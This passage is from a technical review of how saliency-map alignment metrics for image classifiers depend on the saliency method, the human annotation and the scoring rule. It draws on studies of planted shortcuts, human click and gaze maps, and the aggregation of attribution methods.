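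The gap of 26 percentage points is also smaller than the differences among Bang and colleagues' three equally accurate smile detectors, which were also trained on balanced data. One of those detectors scored 0.2% on the mouth, close to the biased model's 0%, although the two experiments outlined the mouth differently. A low mouth score can therefore give a developer a reason to investigate, but it can't show that the model relies on hair.

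Each experiment compared one pair of networks using one saliency method. Bang and colleagues did not try Grad-CAM on the coloured squares or Vanilla Gradients on the smiles, and they used no model-agnostic method in either experiment. Both shortcuts were visible, occupied a definite part of the picture and lay mostly or entirely outside the annotation, which favours a metric based on location.

### When the user does not know the shortcut

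Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an engineer who doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background as cues. Their networks estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays and identified dog breeds. They tested four gradient-based saliency methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

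They defined the correct map for a shortcut model as one that highlighted only the cue. They then measured how closely each real map resembled it using SSIM, the structural similarity index that Binder and colleagues criticised. They treated values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for images with the tag. For the sound model, a high value is a false alarm.

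| Method | Hands: shortcut model | Hands: sound model | Dogs: shortcut model | Dogs: sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, Guided Backpropagation most clearly. But they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient's map resembled the tag-only map more for the sound model than for the shortcut model. An analyst could therefore learn very little from a highlighted tag about whether the network used it.

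The engineer is worse off if none of the available images contain the tag. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two models' maps for untagged images. For the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the maps give no clear warning of an unknown shortcut. On their own scale, though, values below 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different maps for the two models, but an engineer with only one model could not make that comparison.

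The blurred background was the hardest cue to detect. None of the methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some knew it might rely on a shortcut and others did not. Without explanations, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4 in both groups. With SmoothGrad maps, it was 3 in both groups, so the maps made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group with a median as low as 2 knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a user-specified concept, such as "stripes".

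An alignment metric would remove one of these obstacles because it scores every image in the test set. An engineer wouldn't have to find a tagged image by chance, provided that the test set contains some (all of Bang and colleagues' test images contained the cue). But the metric takes its salient set from the same maps, so it would share their false alarms and their weakness with blur.

### A reply to the negative result

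Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that saliency maps contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They trained a classifier to decide from a single map whether it came from a shortcut model or a sound one, instead of asking a person to judge the map.

They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes and three cues: a small square, a vertical stripe and random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30. Guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier achieved the following results with integrated gradients.

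| Cue | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 98.7% |

The classifier did better than guessing even on images without the cue from a class the cue had never appeared with. Its accuracy on these images was 59–69% for dSprites and at least 98% for 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the shortcut in the 3dshapes maps themselves.

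They also cast doubt on the earlier measurements. In a simple test with artificial maps, pure noise had an SSIM of 0.965 with the correct map, close to the perfect score of 1. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, found that two random images had an SSIM close to zero. The scale of the maps may explain the contradiction, because when all the values in two maps are tiny, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and any two maps score as similar. Whatever the explanation, a similarity of 0.65 or 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random map would have scored.

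The reply doesn't give the engineer a practical tool, because training the classifier required 140 models whose dependence on a particular cue was already known. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't build that collection. The two papers are compatible because the maps can differ systematically without a person noticing. Most alignment metrics would probably discard the differences too, since IoU with a digit or a mouth measures only overlap, whereas a classifier can use any detail of the map.

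*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings across groups of three models, using a statistical test over the whole dataset. The method requires no annotation or trained classifier of saliency maps, but it does need other models for the comparison.

### Gradient-based methods and LIME on planted cues

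Zhou and colleagues included a model-agnostic method in their experiments. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, randomised the labels and planted one of five cues: blur around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. They trained 100 networks and analysed the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy.

The measure for each map was the share of the total absolute score that lay in the cue's region, which is the energy-based pointing game with the planted region as the annotation. Since the rest of the picture contained no information about the label, the share should have been close to 100%. When the region covered 40% of the picture, the best method averaged 69%, and a random map would have scored 40%.

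Zhou and colleagues call this method SHAP, but they used GradientSHAP, which is gradient-based. They compared it with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, so LIME was the only model-agnostic method in the test. A gradient-based method performed best, but this is little evidence about model-agnostic methods in general, since KernelSHAP might have done better or worse than LIME.

Even GradientSHAP's performance varied strongly with the cue. It was most reliable with watermarks, where its score for the watermarked region rose with the network's accuracy and the watermark's size. For most other combinations of method and cue, the trends were weak or inconsistent. This is a problem because people most need help with cues they can't easily see.

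Many methods were also better at detecting a watermark's influence when the watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LIME has particular trouble with absent watermarks because it can blank out a watermark but can't add one. A developer who inspects only pictures from the class without the watermark could therefore miss the shortcut.

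The experiments also varied how much the original labels still mattered. If the labels keep their original values with probability r, the Shapley values for a nearly perfect network assign the cue at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 80% at r = 0.7. GradientSHAP's scores for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range for watermarks, but only on pictures that contained one. With the other cues, even GradientSHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, showed no such trend.

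Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights as saliency scores for text. They replaced every article in a set of beer reviews with "the" if the review's new label was positive and "a" if it was negative. The network learned this rule with more than 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. An analyst using those weights would have had almost no evidence that the network was relying on the articles instead of what the reviews said about the beer.

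Other researchers have planted cues as backdoors, small patches that make a network choose a particular wrong class. *What Do You See?* (2020) treats the patch as the region a saliency map should highlight. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a watermark instead, to keep the altered pictures closer to the network's training pictures.

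### Newer tests and their definitions of truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, September 2026) compares the two families more broadly. Its image tests use silhouettes of artificial birds made from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The paper defines a part's true importance as the drop in the network's output when that part is removed. The training data included birds with missing parts, so the network had already seen similar images.

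The table gives two of their measures. Similarity is the sum, over all features, of the smaller of the method's score and the true importance, and a perfect map scores 1. AUC measures how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, and a random map scores 0.5.

| Method | Family | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Gradient-based | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient-based | 0.380 | 0.510 |
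| Plain gradient | Gradient-based | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | Model-agnostic | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | Model-agnostic | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | Model-agnostic | 0.293 | 0.932 |

Gradient-based methods did best on similarity, but their lead was small compared with the variation between pictures. LIME and KernelSHAP led clearly on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the AUC lead to the algorithm that divides each picture into pieces, which separates the bird from the background before the network is used. The two methods still failed to identify which parts of the bird mattered. Their scores on an alignment metric that used an outline of the whole bird would reflect the separation but not this failure.

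On tabular data with three features, the plain gradient had an almost perfect similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.642 for integrated gradients, 0.601 for KernelSHAP and 0.560 for LIME. But Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the change in output when its value fell by one step out of 100. That is very nearly the derivative, so the plain gradient had a large advantage. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP instead measured each feature's contribution relative to a baseline of zero.

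The time-series tests covered only model-agnostic methods. RISE did best, with a similarity of 0.522, followed by LIME with 0.442. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, possibly because it treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature.

Model-agnostic methods can have a similar advantage. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that hides the part of a picture showing a concept, such as a smile, and measures the change in the model's output. It agreed with the true importance of concepts better than TCAV, which needs access to a network's internals. But the researchers had also calculated the true importance by hiding parts of pictures, which they acknowledge could inflate their method's results. They ran a further experiment to address this.

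Some benchmarks define the correct explanation by the data rather than by the network. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label but help a network remove noise from other features. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus the brightness of the room, and x₂ is the brightness alone. The model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The benchmark would treat any importance given to x₂ as an error, since brightness carries no information about the label. But the model uses x₂, so a saliency map that ignored it would be unfaithful to the model.

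*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that simple edge detectors have outperformed more advanced saliency methods when suppressor variables are present. Edge detectors ignore the network, so their success shows that this kind of benchmark measures whether a map finds the informative object. That is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness to the model's reasoning, which an alignment metric needs from its proxy.

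Neither gradient-based nor model-agnostic methods have consistently done better. Gradient-based methods did best when the test measured small changes, and GradientSHAP did best on Zhou and colleagues' planted cues. Model-agnostic methods did best when the test depended most on separating an object from its background. To choose a method for a particular project, a developer can follow Zhou and colleagues' advice to "dry run" it by training a network that is guaranteed to use a known cue and checking that the method highlights that cue. For an alignment metric, the dry run should also include a sound model and several kinds of cue, including a faint one, because a method that finds a watermark may still miss a blur.

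## How the human annotation and the scoring rule change the result

After choosing a saliency method, an analyst still has to choose a human annotation and a rule for comparing it with the saliency map. Either choice can change a model's score, and sometimes its rank among other models, even when the maps stay the same.

### The part of an object that people need

An annotation can include too much, like Boggust and colleagues' box around a dog, or too little, like their outline of a hockey puck, and the two cases affect the score differently.

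Suppose a dog's face takes up 20 pixels, its whole body 80, and the bounding box around the dog 160. If a network recognises the dog by its face, as a person might, a faithful saliency map marks exactly those 20 pixels.

| Annotation | IoU | Ground truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Outline of the body | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Box | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

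An annotation that is too large lowers IoU, but saliency coverage and the pointing game score stay at their maximum because the face lies inside all three annotations. If the network recognizes a puck from the rink and a player's stick, however, a faithful map has no overlap with the outline of the puck, and every measure is zero. An analyst can avoid the penalty for an oversized annotation by choosing a different measure, but this doesn't help when the annotation leaves out the evidence the network uses.

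### Three accurate smile detectors

Bang and colleagues call the definition of a human explanation "inherently subjective", and their three equally accurate smile detectors show how the choice of annotation affects the result. The table gives the average IoU of each network's Grad-CAM maps with three annotations of the face.

| Annotation | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.312 | 0.022 | 0.151 |
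| Nose | 0.080 | 0.237 | 0.172 |
| Skin | 0.131 | 0.236 | 0.201 |

The order from best to worst is A, C, B when scored against the mouth and B, C, A against the nose or the skin. The ranking reverses although the networks, maps, cutoff and formula are the same.

It is therefore hard to say which network is aligned with people. Bang and colleagues point out that people can detect a smile from the mouth, eyes, cheeks or a combination of them, and that the right annotation depends on the use. For people with facial paralysis, a developer might require the network to rely on the mouth. For people in masks, they suggest a network that relies on other features. Network B would still be a poor choice, since a mask usually covers the nose as well.

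It is uncertain whether network B relies on the nose, which isn't on their list of features that reveal a smile, so it may not be the least aligned of the three. The top pixel of its maps fell on the nose in only 54% of pictures. In about 43%, it fell elsewhere on the face, perhaps on a cheek, since it was almost always on skin and almost never on the mouth or eyes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could also place the centre of a blob on the nose when the evidence lay on both sides of it. Bang and colleagues didn't check this result with another saliency method.

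They recommend comparing a model with every plausible human explanation, to avoid penalising it for a different but equally good reason. A single annotation covering all the plausible features could not replace these separate comparisons. With the skin annotation, the pointing game could hardly distinguish the three networks, because the top pixel fell on skin in more than 99% of pictures for each of them.

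### Asking people to mark what matters

Researchers can also collect annotations specifically for this comparison. In a game called Clicktionary, one player reveals small parts of a picture and another tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's human importance is the share of players who reveal it. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) compared the resulting maps with those from three saliency methods applied to one neural network. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed a weak relationship with the human maps, and sensitivity analysis showed essentially none, with a correlation of 0.03. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, also showed none, even with the weights that best matched people.

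A second game, ClickMe, replaced the player who guesses with a neural network, so it could cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures instead of 200. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used the ClickMe maps to compare 84 networks with people. People mostly chose parts of the face for animals, and they chose the parts that make an object usable, such as the spade of a shovel, for tools and other objects. An outline of the whole object would have missed these preferences.

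Fel and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each network's saliency map and the human map for the same picture. To measure how well people agree with one another, they also split the players into random halves and correlated the halves' maps, which gave 0.66. They divided each network's correlation by this figure, so that 100% would mean agreeing with people as well as people agree among themselves.

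DenseNet121 had the highest alignment, 38%. Alignment was lower among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its alignment was 22%, about the same as that of BagNet33, which had 63% accuracy. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps, and again after shrinking the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so small differences in position don't explain it.

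The networks' scores look less impressive next to a simple control. Fel and colleagues averaged all the human maps and scored the result as if it came from a network. The average map ignores the content of any particular picture, but objects in ImageNet are usually near the centre, and so are people's clicks. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this map.

They then tried to restore alignment by training networks with a "neural harmonizer", which penalizes differences between a network's saliency map and the human map at several scales. In a vision transformer trained this way, alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by about 4%.

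### Whether the trade-off depends on the saliency method

Fel and colleagues used the plain gradient in their main comparison because they could apply it to all 84 networks without special settings. Bang and colleagues later found that plain gradients give transformers blocky maps and low scores. This could affect where the transformers fall on the trade-off, but it can't explain the whole trade-off, since ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

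Fel and colleagues made one check with attention rollout, which follows a transformer's attention weights through its layers to estimate how much each patch of the picture contributes. The large improvement disappeared with attention rollout maps. The harmonized transformer had a correlation of 0.38 with people, and the ordinary one had 0.393. Fel and colleagues suggest that their training changed how the network turns visual information into a decision but not how it allocates attention. A less favourable explanation is that the gradient maps improved because the training directly rewarded better ones, which is a general risk of training on an alignment score.

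*Learning what and where to attend* (2018) had earlier trained a network's attention maps on ClickMe. With this training, the attention maps explained 87.62% of the variability in the human maps, up from 62.96%, and accuracy also improved. In both projects, the score rose for the kind of map that the researchers had used in training.

The best defence of the harmonizer is an experiment that used no saliency maps of the networks. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures that revealed only parts of an object, chosen from the Clicktionary maps, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether the object was an animal. They showed the networks the same pictures and compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the object was visible. More accurate networks again tended to match people less well, and the harmonized transformer matched people better than the ordinary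 one, although it had not been trained on this task.

Two reasonable sources of human evidence can rank the same networks quite differently. With the harmonized networks excluded, alignment scores from ClickMe and Clicktionary had a correlation of 0.77, those from ClickMe and the timed experiment 0.51, and those from Clicktionary and the timed experiment only 0.21, which was not statistically significant.

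Later work supports a trade-off between accuracy and alignment but doesn't settle the question about saliency methods. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared ClickMe maps with smoothed gradients from a larger collection of networks. Alignment rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply. The best match came from a network trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture (adversarial training), which captured about half the variance in the human maps.

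Such training changes the quantity that a gradient measures, so some of this network's high score may come from tidier gradients. Fel's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a link between a model's robustness and how well its explanations match human reasoning. This could mean that robust networks rely more on the evidence humans use, or that gradients describe robust networks better. A test with a model-agnostic method such as occlusion could help distinguish these possibilities.

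Linsley and colleagues also compared networks with primates without using saliency maps, by measuring how well the networks' internal activity predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. In one set of recordings, more accurate networks made better predictions up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and worse ones beyond that. This makes it more plausible that the most accurate networks process pictures differently from primates, though it doesn't show which parts of a picture the networks rely on.

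Another weakness of comparing many networks is that they differ in design, size and training data all at once. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept these fixed within each test and varied only the training goal. The goals ranged from learning only to assign labels to learning only what pictures look like. On six tests, including ClickMe with Fel and colleagues' scoring, networks trained on a mixture of the two goals matched people best. Five of the tests used no saliency maps, so the pattern as a whole doesn't depend on any saliency method.

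*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used records of human gaze instead of clicks. Training a vision transformer's attention on these records improved its match with people on five measures, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement was largest for pictures on which viewers disagreed most about where to look. An equivalent procedure on a convolutional network, ResNet-50, reduced its correlation with human gaze from 0.39 to 0.11 and its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes the difference to the transformer's separate attention mechanism. But the saliency maps came from attention rollout for the transformer and Grad-CAM for ResNet-50, so the saliency method changed along with the network.

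### Five choices behind one score

Karagoz and colleagues tested several of these choices together. They treat an alignment score as the result of a configuration with five parts:

- the saliency method
- the shape of the annotation
- the metric
- whether the metric uses the graded saliency scores ("soft") or only the features kept after a cut ("hard")
- where the cut falls, if there is one

Each object's four annotations come from a single outline. The region fills the outline, the boundary follows its edge, the box encloses it, and the point is a small marker near its centre. All four mark the same tumour or triangle, so they differ only in shape.

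Karagoz and colleagues used four datasets: flat geometric shapes, solid geometric shapes, brain scans with tumours and chest scans with signs of COVID-19. They trained one network on each dataset and made saliency maps with Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the plain gradient. They scored the maps with IoU, the pointing game, its energy-based version and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are. For the hard versions, they kept the top 10% of each map.

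The metrics have different scales, so the scores were standardised before they were averaged. For each annotation shape, the reported standardised scores of the four methods add up to zero, so a high score means that a method did better than the other three. For example, the best annotation shape for Grad-CAM is the one that gives it the greatest advantage over the other methods.

They then ranked the four shapes for each saliency method, once with soft scores and once with hard scores, and compared the orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The last two columns below give the method that scored highest against the region annotation in their detailed results.

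| Dataset | Average τ | Methods whose best shape changed | Leading method, soft | Leading method, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.67 | 1 of 4 | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Solid shapes | 0.42 | 2 of 4 | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 1 of 4 | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest scans | −0.17 | 3 of 4 | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |

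On the chest scans, the order of the shapes reversed completely for Guided Grad-CAM, and the box fell from first place to last for Grad-CAM. These scans had only 50 annotated examples, and their scores varied more than the other scores when Karagoz and colleagues resampled the data. Some other changes were trivial. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's best shape changed from the box to the region, but the two shapes' hard scores were nearly equal, at 1.206 and 1.212.

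The values of τ describe the shapes of the annotations and don't directly measure anything about the models. The study used only one network per dataset, so it can't show whether switching from soft to hard scores would change which network a developer chooses. It does show that the switch can reverse a comparison between saliency methods. On the brain scans, a researcher using the region annotation would have preferred Guided Grad-CAM with soft scores and Grad-CAM with hard ones.

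Karagoz and colleagues recommend matching the metric and annotation to the kind of map a method produces, for example using regions and overlap for compact maps. This keeps a method from scoring lower merely because of the style of its maps. But an analyst who picks the annotation shape to suit a method will tend to get a higher score regardless of what the network relied on. The shape should depend first on what the person needed to see. A radiologist who diagnoses a tumour by its ragged edge has a reason to prefer a boundary annotation, even if the saliency method produces smooth blobs.

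### What happens when the threshold moves

A small example shows why metrics respond differently to the cut. Suppose a 100-pixel image has 20 annotated pixels, and a saliency map ranks all of them above the other 80.

| Pixels kept | Pointing game | Saliency coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

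The pointing game score is the same at every threshold, because the highest-scoring pixel is always kept. IoU rises and then falls as more pixels are kept, and it can reach 1 only when the number of pixels kept equals the number in the annotation.

The Hausdorff distance can change even more abruptly. It is the largest distance from any pixel in either set to the nearest pixel in the other set. With 20 pixels kept, it is zero. If the next pixel added to the salient set lies eight pixels from the annotation, the distance jumps to eight, while IoU falls only from 1 to 0.95.

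Karagoz and colleagues tried ten cuts, from the top 1% of pixels to the whole picture. The pointing game was generally the most stable across them, IoU and the energy-based measure were moderately sensitive, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive. On the brain scans, however, for three of the annotation shapes, the pointing game for Grad-CAM settled only after the cut kept 20–30% of the pixels. By the usual formula, the cut should not have affected the pointing game score, so the calculation probably used the map after cutting in some way.

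Stability across thresholds has limited value, since the pointing game is stable because it ignores all but one pixel. Karagoz and colleagues count a metric as stable once it stays close to its final value, which is its value when the cut keeps every pixel. At that point, the salient set is the whole picture, and IoU is the share of the picture that the annotation covers. For Grad-CAM on the flat shapes, IoU with the box settled only when the cut kept 90% of the pixels. A score at that cut would be very stable but give almost no information about the map. Karagoz and colleagues' advice to report how a score changes with the threshold is more useful than a search for the range where it stops changing.

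### A comparison with human gaze

Some rankings stay the same when the metric changes. Christian and colleagues used five further measures to check that captioning networks with an LSTM match human gaze better than those with a transformer. On two captioning tasks, they compared each LSTM network with the transformer network that processed images in the same way, and the LSTM network did better in all 20 comparisons. The six measures could have disagreed, since some compare whole maps and others compare only the places where people looked most.

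They also blurred the networks' maps by different amounts, in case one design benefited from smoother maps. Blurring raised every network's score, but the LSTM networks still scored highest when each network's maps were blurred by the amount that suited it best.

The same maps give nearly the opposite impression when compared by how widely they spread attention. The LSTMs spread theirs almost evenly over about 195 of the picture's 196 patches. People concentrated on the equivalent of 18 patches in one task and 26 in the other, and the transformers were closer to this than the LSTMs were. Rank correlation uses only the order of the patches, so an almost uniform map can score well if its tiny differences rank the patches as people do. Christian and colleagues add that a diffuse map may match people better because people glance around a new scene before settling on anything.

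Gaze is also an imperfect annotation. Twenty-seven people described what someone in the picture was paying attention to, and 22 described the scene as a whole. The two groups' average gaze maps correlated at 0.66, so the task affected where people looked. An analyst who compares a network with gaze recorded for a different task may mistake the effect of the task for misalignment.

Simple guesses scored very well. For scene descriptions, using people's average gaze on the other 199 pictures to predict their gaze on each picture reached 94% of the agreement between people, more than any of the four networks. In the other task, a mask covering everyone in the picture reached 98%. After Christian and colleagues removed the effect of the centre, the best network's score on scene descriptions fell from 89% to 54%. Each LSTM network still scored higher than its transformer counterpart in both tasks,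 but one of the four differences was no longer statistically significant.

Even the percentages depend on how researchers calculate the human ceiling. Christian and colleagues correlated the gaze of individual people, which gave a ceiling of 0.272 for the task about other people's attention. Fel and colleagues correlated averages over groups of players, which removes much individual variation, and got 0.66. In Christian and colleagues' task, the best captioning network had a correlation of 0.243 with people, or 89% of the ceiling. DenseNet121's 38% in the ClickMe comparison corresponds to a similar correlation, about 0.25.

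## Designing a metric that several saliency methods can check

An analyst can fix the annotation and scoring rule before seeing any results, but the score will still depend on the saliency method. The table lists seven ways to deal with this and roughly how long each takes to compare two models on 1,000 pictures, estimated from the timings in *Saliency Cards*.

| Design | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
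| One named method | Score both models with one method and limit the claim to it | 2,000 maps, or about three minutes with integrated gradients |
| Panel | Repeat with several methods and report every score | 2,000 more maps per method, or almost six hours for KernelSHAP |
| Rankings | Use the panel only to put the models in order | Same as the panel |
| Merged maps | Combine each picture's maps into one and score that | Same as the panel, plus a choice of weights |
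| Training for agreement | Retrain each model with a penalty when methods disagree | A new training run per model |
| Direct test | Alter the annotated region and measure the output | About 6,000 runs of the models |
| Concepts | Measure sensitivity to concepts such as "stripes" | Example pictures for each concept, and access to the model's internals |

### One method or a panel

A claim about one named method takes little work to test and is easy to defend. Elangovan and Ting accept such claims about stability, as long as researchers don't generalise them. They also want regulators to require medical device manufacturers to name the saliency method and validate the device again if they change it. But readers usually care about the model rather than the method, and a developer can try several methods and publish the most flattering result. For example, the developer of an X-ray classifier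 built on InceptionV3 could report its stability under LayerCAM and leave out the lower figure under Grad-CAM++.

A panel makes this harder if the developer names its members in advance. Elangovan and Ting ask for at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also suggest that benchmarks penalise models whose scores vary between methods, using the variance

σ² = (1/k) Σ (Sₐ − S̄)²

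where Sₐ is the model's score under method a, S̄ is its average score and k is the number of methods. In their X-ray study, this gives 0.00002 for DenseNet201 and 0.0045 for InceptionV3.

The variance penalty could backfire with alignment scores, because saliency methods have different scales. Suppose one model scores 0.05 under one method and 0.15 under another, while a second model scores 0.15 and 0.45 under the same methods. The second model scores three times as high under both, but its variance is nine times as high, so it is penalized more. A model that scored zero under every method would have no variance and therefore no penalty.

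### Rankings and merged maps

Comparing rankings avoids the problem of scale. For the four networks that Morrison and colleagues tested, the two orders have a Kendall's τ of −0.33, because four of the six pairs are in opposite order. With only two models, two methods that ranked them at random would agree half the time, and four methods would all agree one time in eight. Rankings also can't show whether a model meets a hospital's minimum score.

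Other researchers merge the maps before scoring them. *MESD* (2026) rescales each map and takes a weighted average. *WISCA* (2025) also accounts for the model's confidence in its prediction. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights that most improve the merged map's robustness and faithfulness.

Averaging scores across saliency methods can hide a feature's importance. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of a feature that scores v, v and −2v under three methods. The average is zero, although every method marks the feature as relevant. The paper proposes a merged ranking that penalises the disagreement but still gives the feature some weight.

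A merged map can even contradict most of the maps it combines. In the earlier example of a dog's two ears and a patch of grass, three methods gave scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), and the plain gradient gave (0, 0, 0.2). Rescaling each map to add up to 1 and averaging the four gives about (0.31, 0.31, 0.38). Only the grass is above the average of 0.33, so the merged map has an IoU of 0 with the ears, although three of the four methods had an IoU of 1.

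*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently, so an analyst who gives more weight to the most faithful method has to defend the choice of measure. Elangovan and Ting add that when two methods support opposite conclusions, a hospital can't tell from a composite score which conclusion to act on.

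### Training models so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the models instead of the maps. They trained networks to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two saliency methods

where λ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy. They measured disagreement by correlating both the scores and their ranks, because two maps can match closely on one and poorly on the other. The two methods were the plain gradient and integrated gradients, since this kind of training needs methods that are themselves differentiable.

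On a table of housing data, the two methods put 87% of feature pairs in the same order after ordinary training and 96% after training for agreement. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On a table of electricity data, training for agreement reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

To check whether the methods now agreed on meaningless maps, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one random feature among the top five for 11.8% of inputs after ordinary training and 9.1% after training for agreement. A random ranking would have done so for more than 98% of inputs. This is good evidence that the maps remained informative, but the test doesn't cover shortcuts. Unlike a random feature, a hospital tag may predict the label very well, and the methods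 could all agree on the tag.

The training also made the networks more nearly linear, as we would expect if the gradient at the input has to match the average gradient along a path. Linearity can't fully explain the gain in agreement, because networks made similarly linear by a standard penalty on large weights showed almost none. All three datasets had only six or seven features, so the results may not carry over to images. For an alignment metric, the bigger limitation is that the procedure produces a new model, so developers can't use it to learn about one they already have.

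### Tests that need no saliency map

A direct test replaces the annotated region, measures how far the output falls, then does the same for the rest of the picture. In the example of the ears and the grass, removing both ears lowers the output from 1.2 to 0.2, and removing the grass lowers it to 1.0. Occlusion had missed the ears, but this test removes them together because the annotation includes both. The test also follows Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question precisely and query the model.

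As with occlusion, the replacement can mislead. The network might recognise a dog from the outline of a dog-shaped grey hole, so the analyst should vary the shape of the hole as well as the filling. A large fall in output after changing the background also doesn't identify what in the background the model was using.

Concept-based comparison suits cues that have no specific location in an image, such as blur or colour. With TCAV, an analyst collects pictures that show a concept and others that don't, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them, and measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody has thought of.

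*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced TCAV, also tested how well people could get the same information as TCAV from saliency maps. The networks had learned from pictures with captions written on them, and the researchers had estimated whether the picture or the caption mattered more to each network. Fifty people tried to judge this from maps made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

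### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose 10% of models use a shortcut, and a saliency method gives a low alignment score to 80% of those models and 30% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 80 of the 100 that use a shortcut and 270 of the 900 that don't will score low. A low score therefore raises the chance that a model uses a shortcut from 10% to 80/350, or about 23%.

Suppose a second method with the same error rates also gives a low score. If the two methods err independently, both give low scores to 64 shortcut models and 81 sound ones, so the chance that the model uses a shortcut rises from 23% to 64/145, or 44%. If they always err on the same models, the chance stays at 23%. If the second method repeats the first method's result half the time and is independent otherwise, the chance is 29%.

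High scores are stronger evidence with these error rates. One high score lowers the chance of a shortcut to 3%, and high scores from two independent methods lower it to just under 1%. If the two methods disagree, the chance is 8%, slightly lower than before anyone computed a map.

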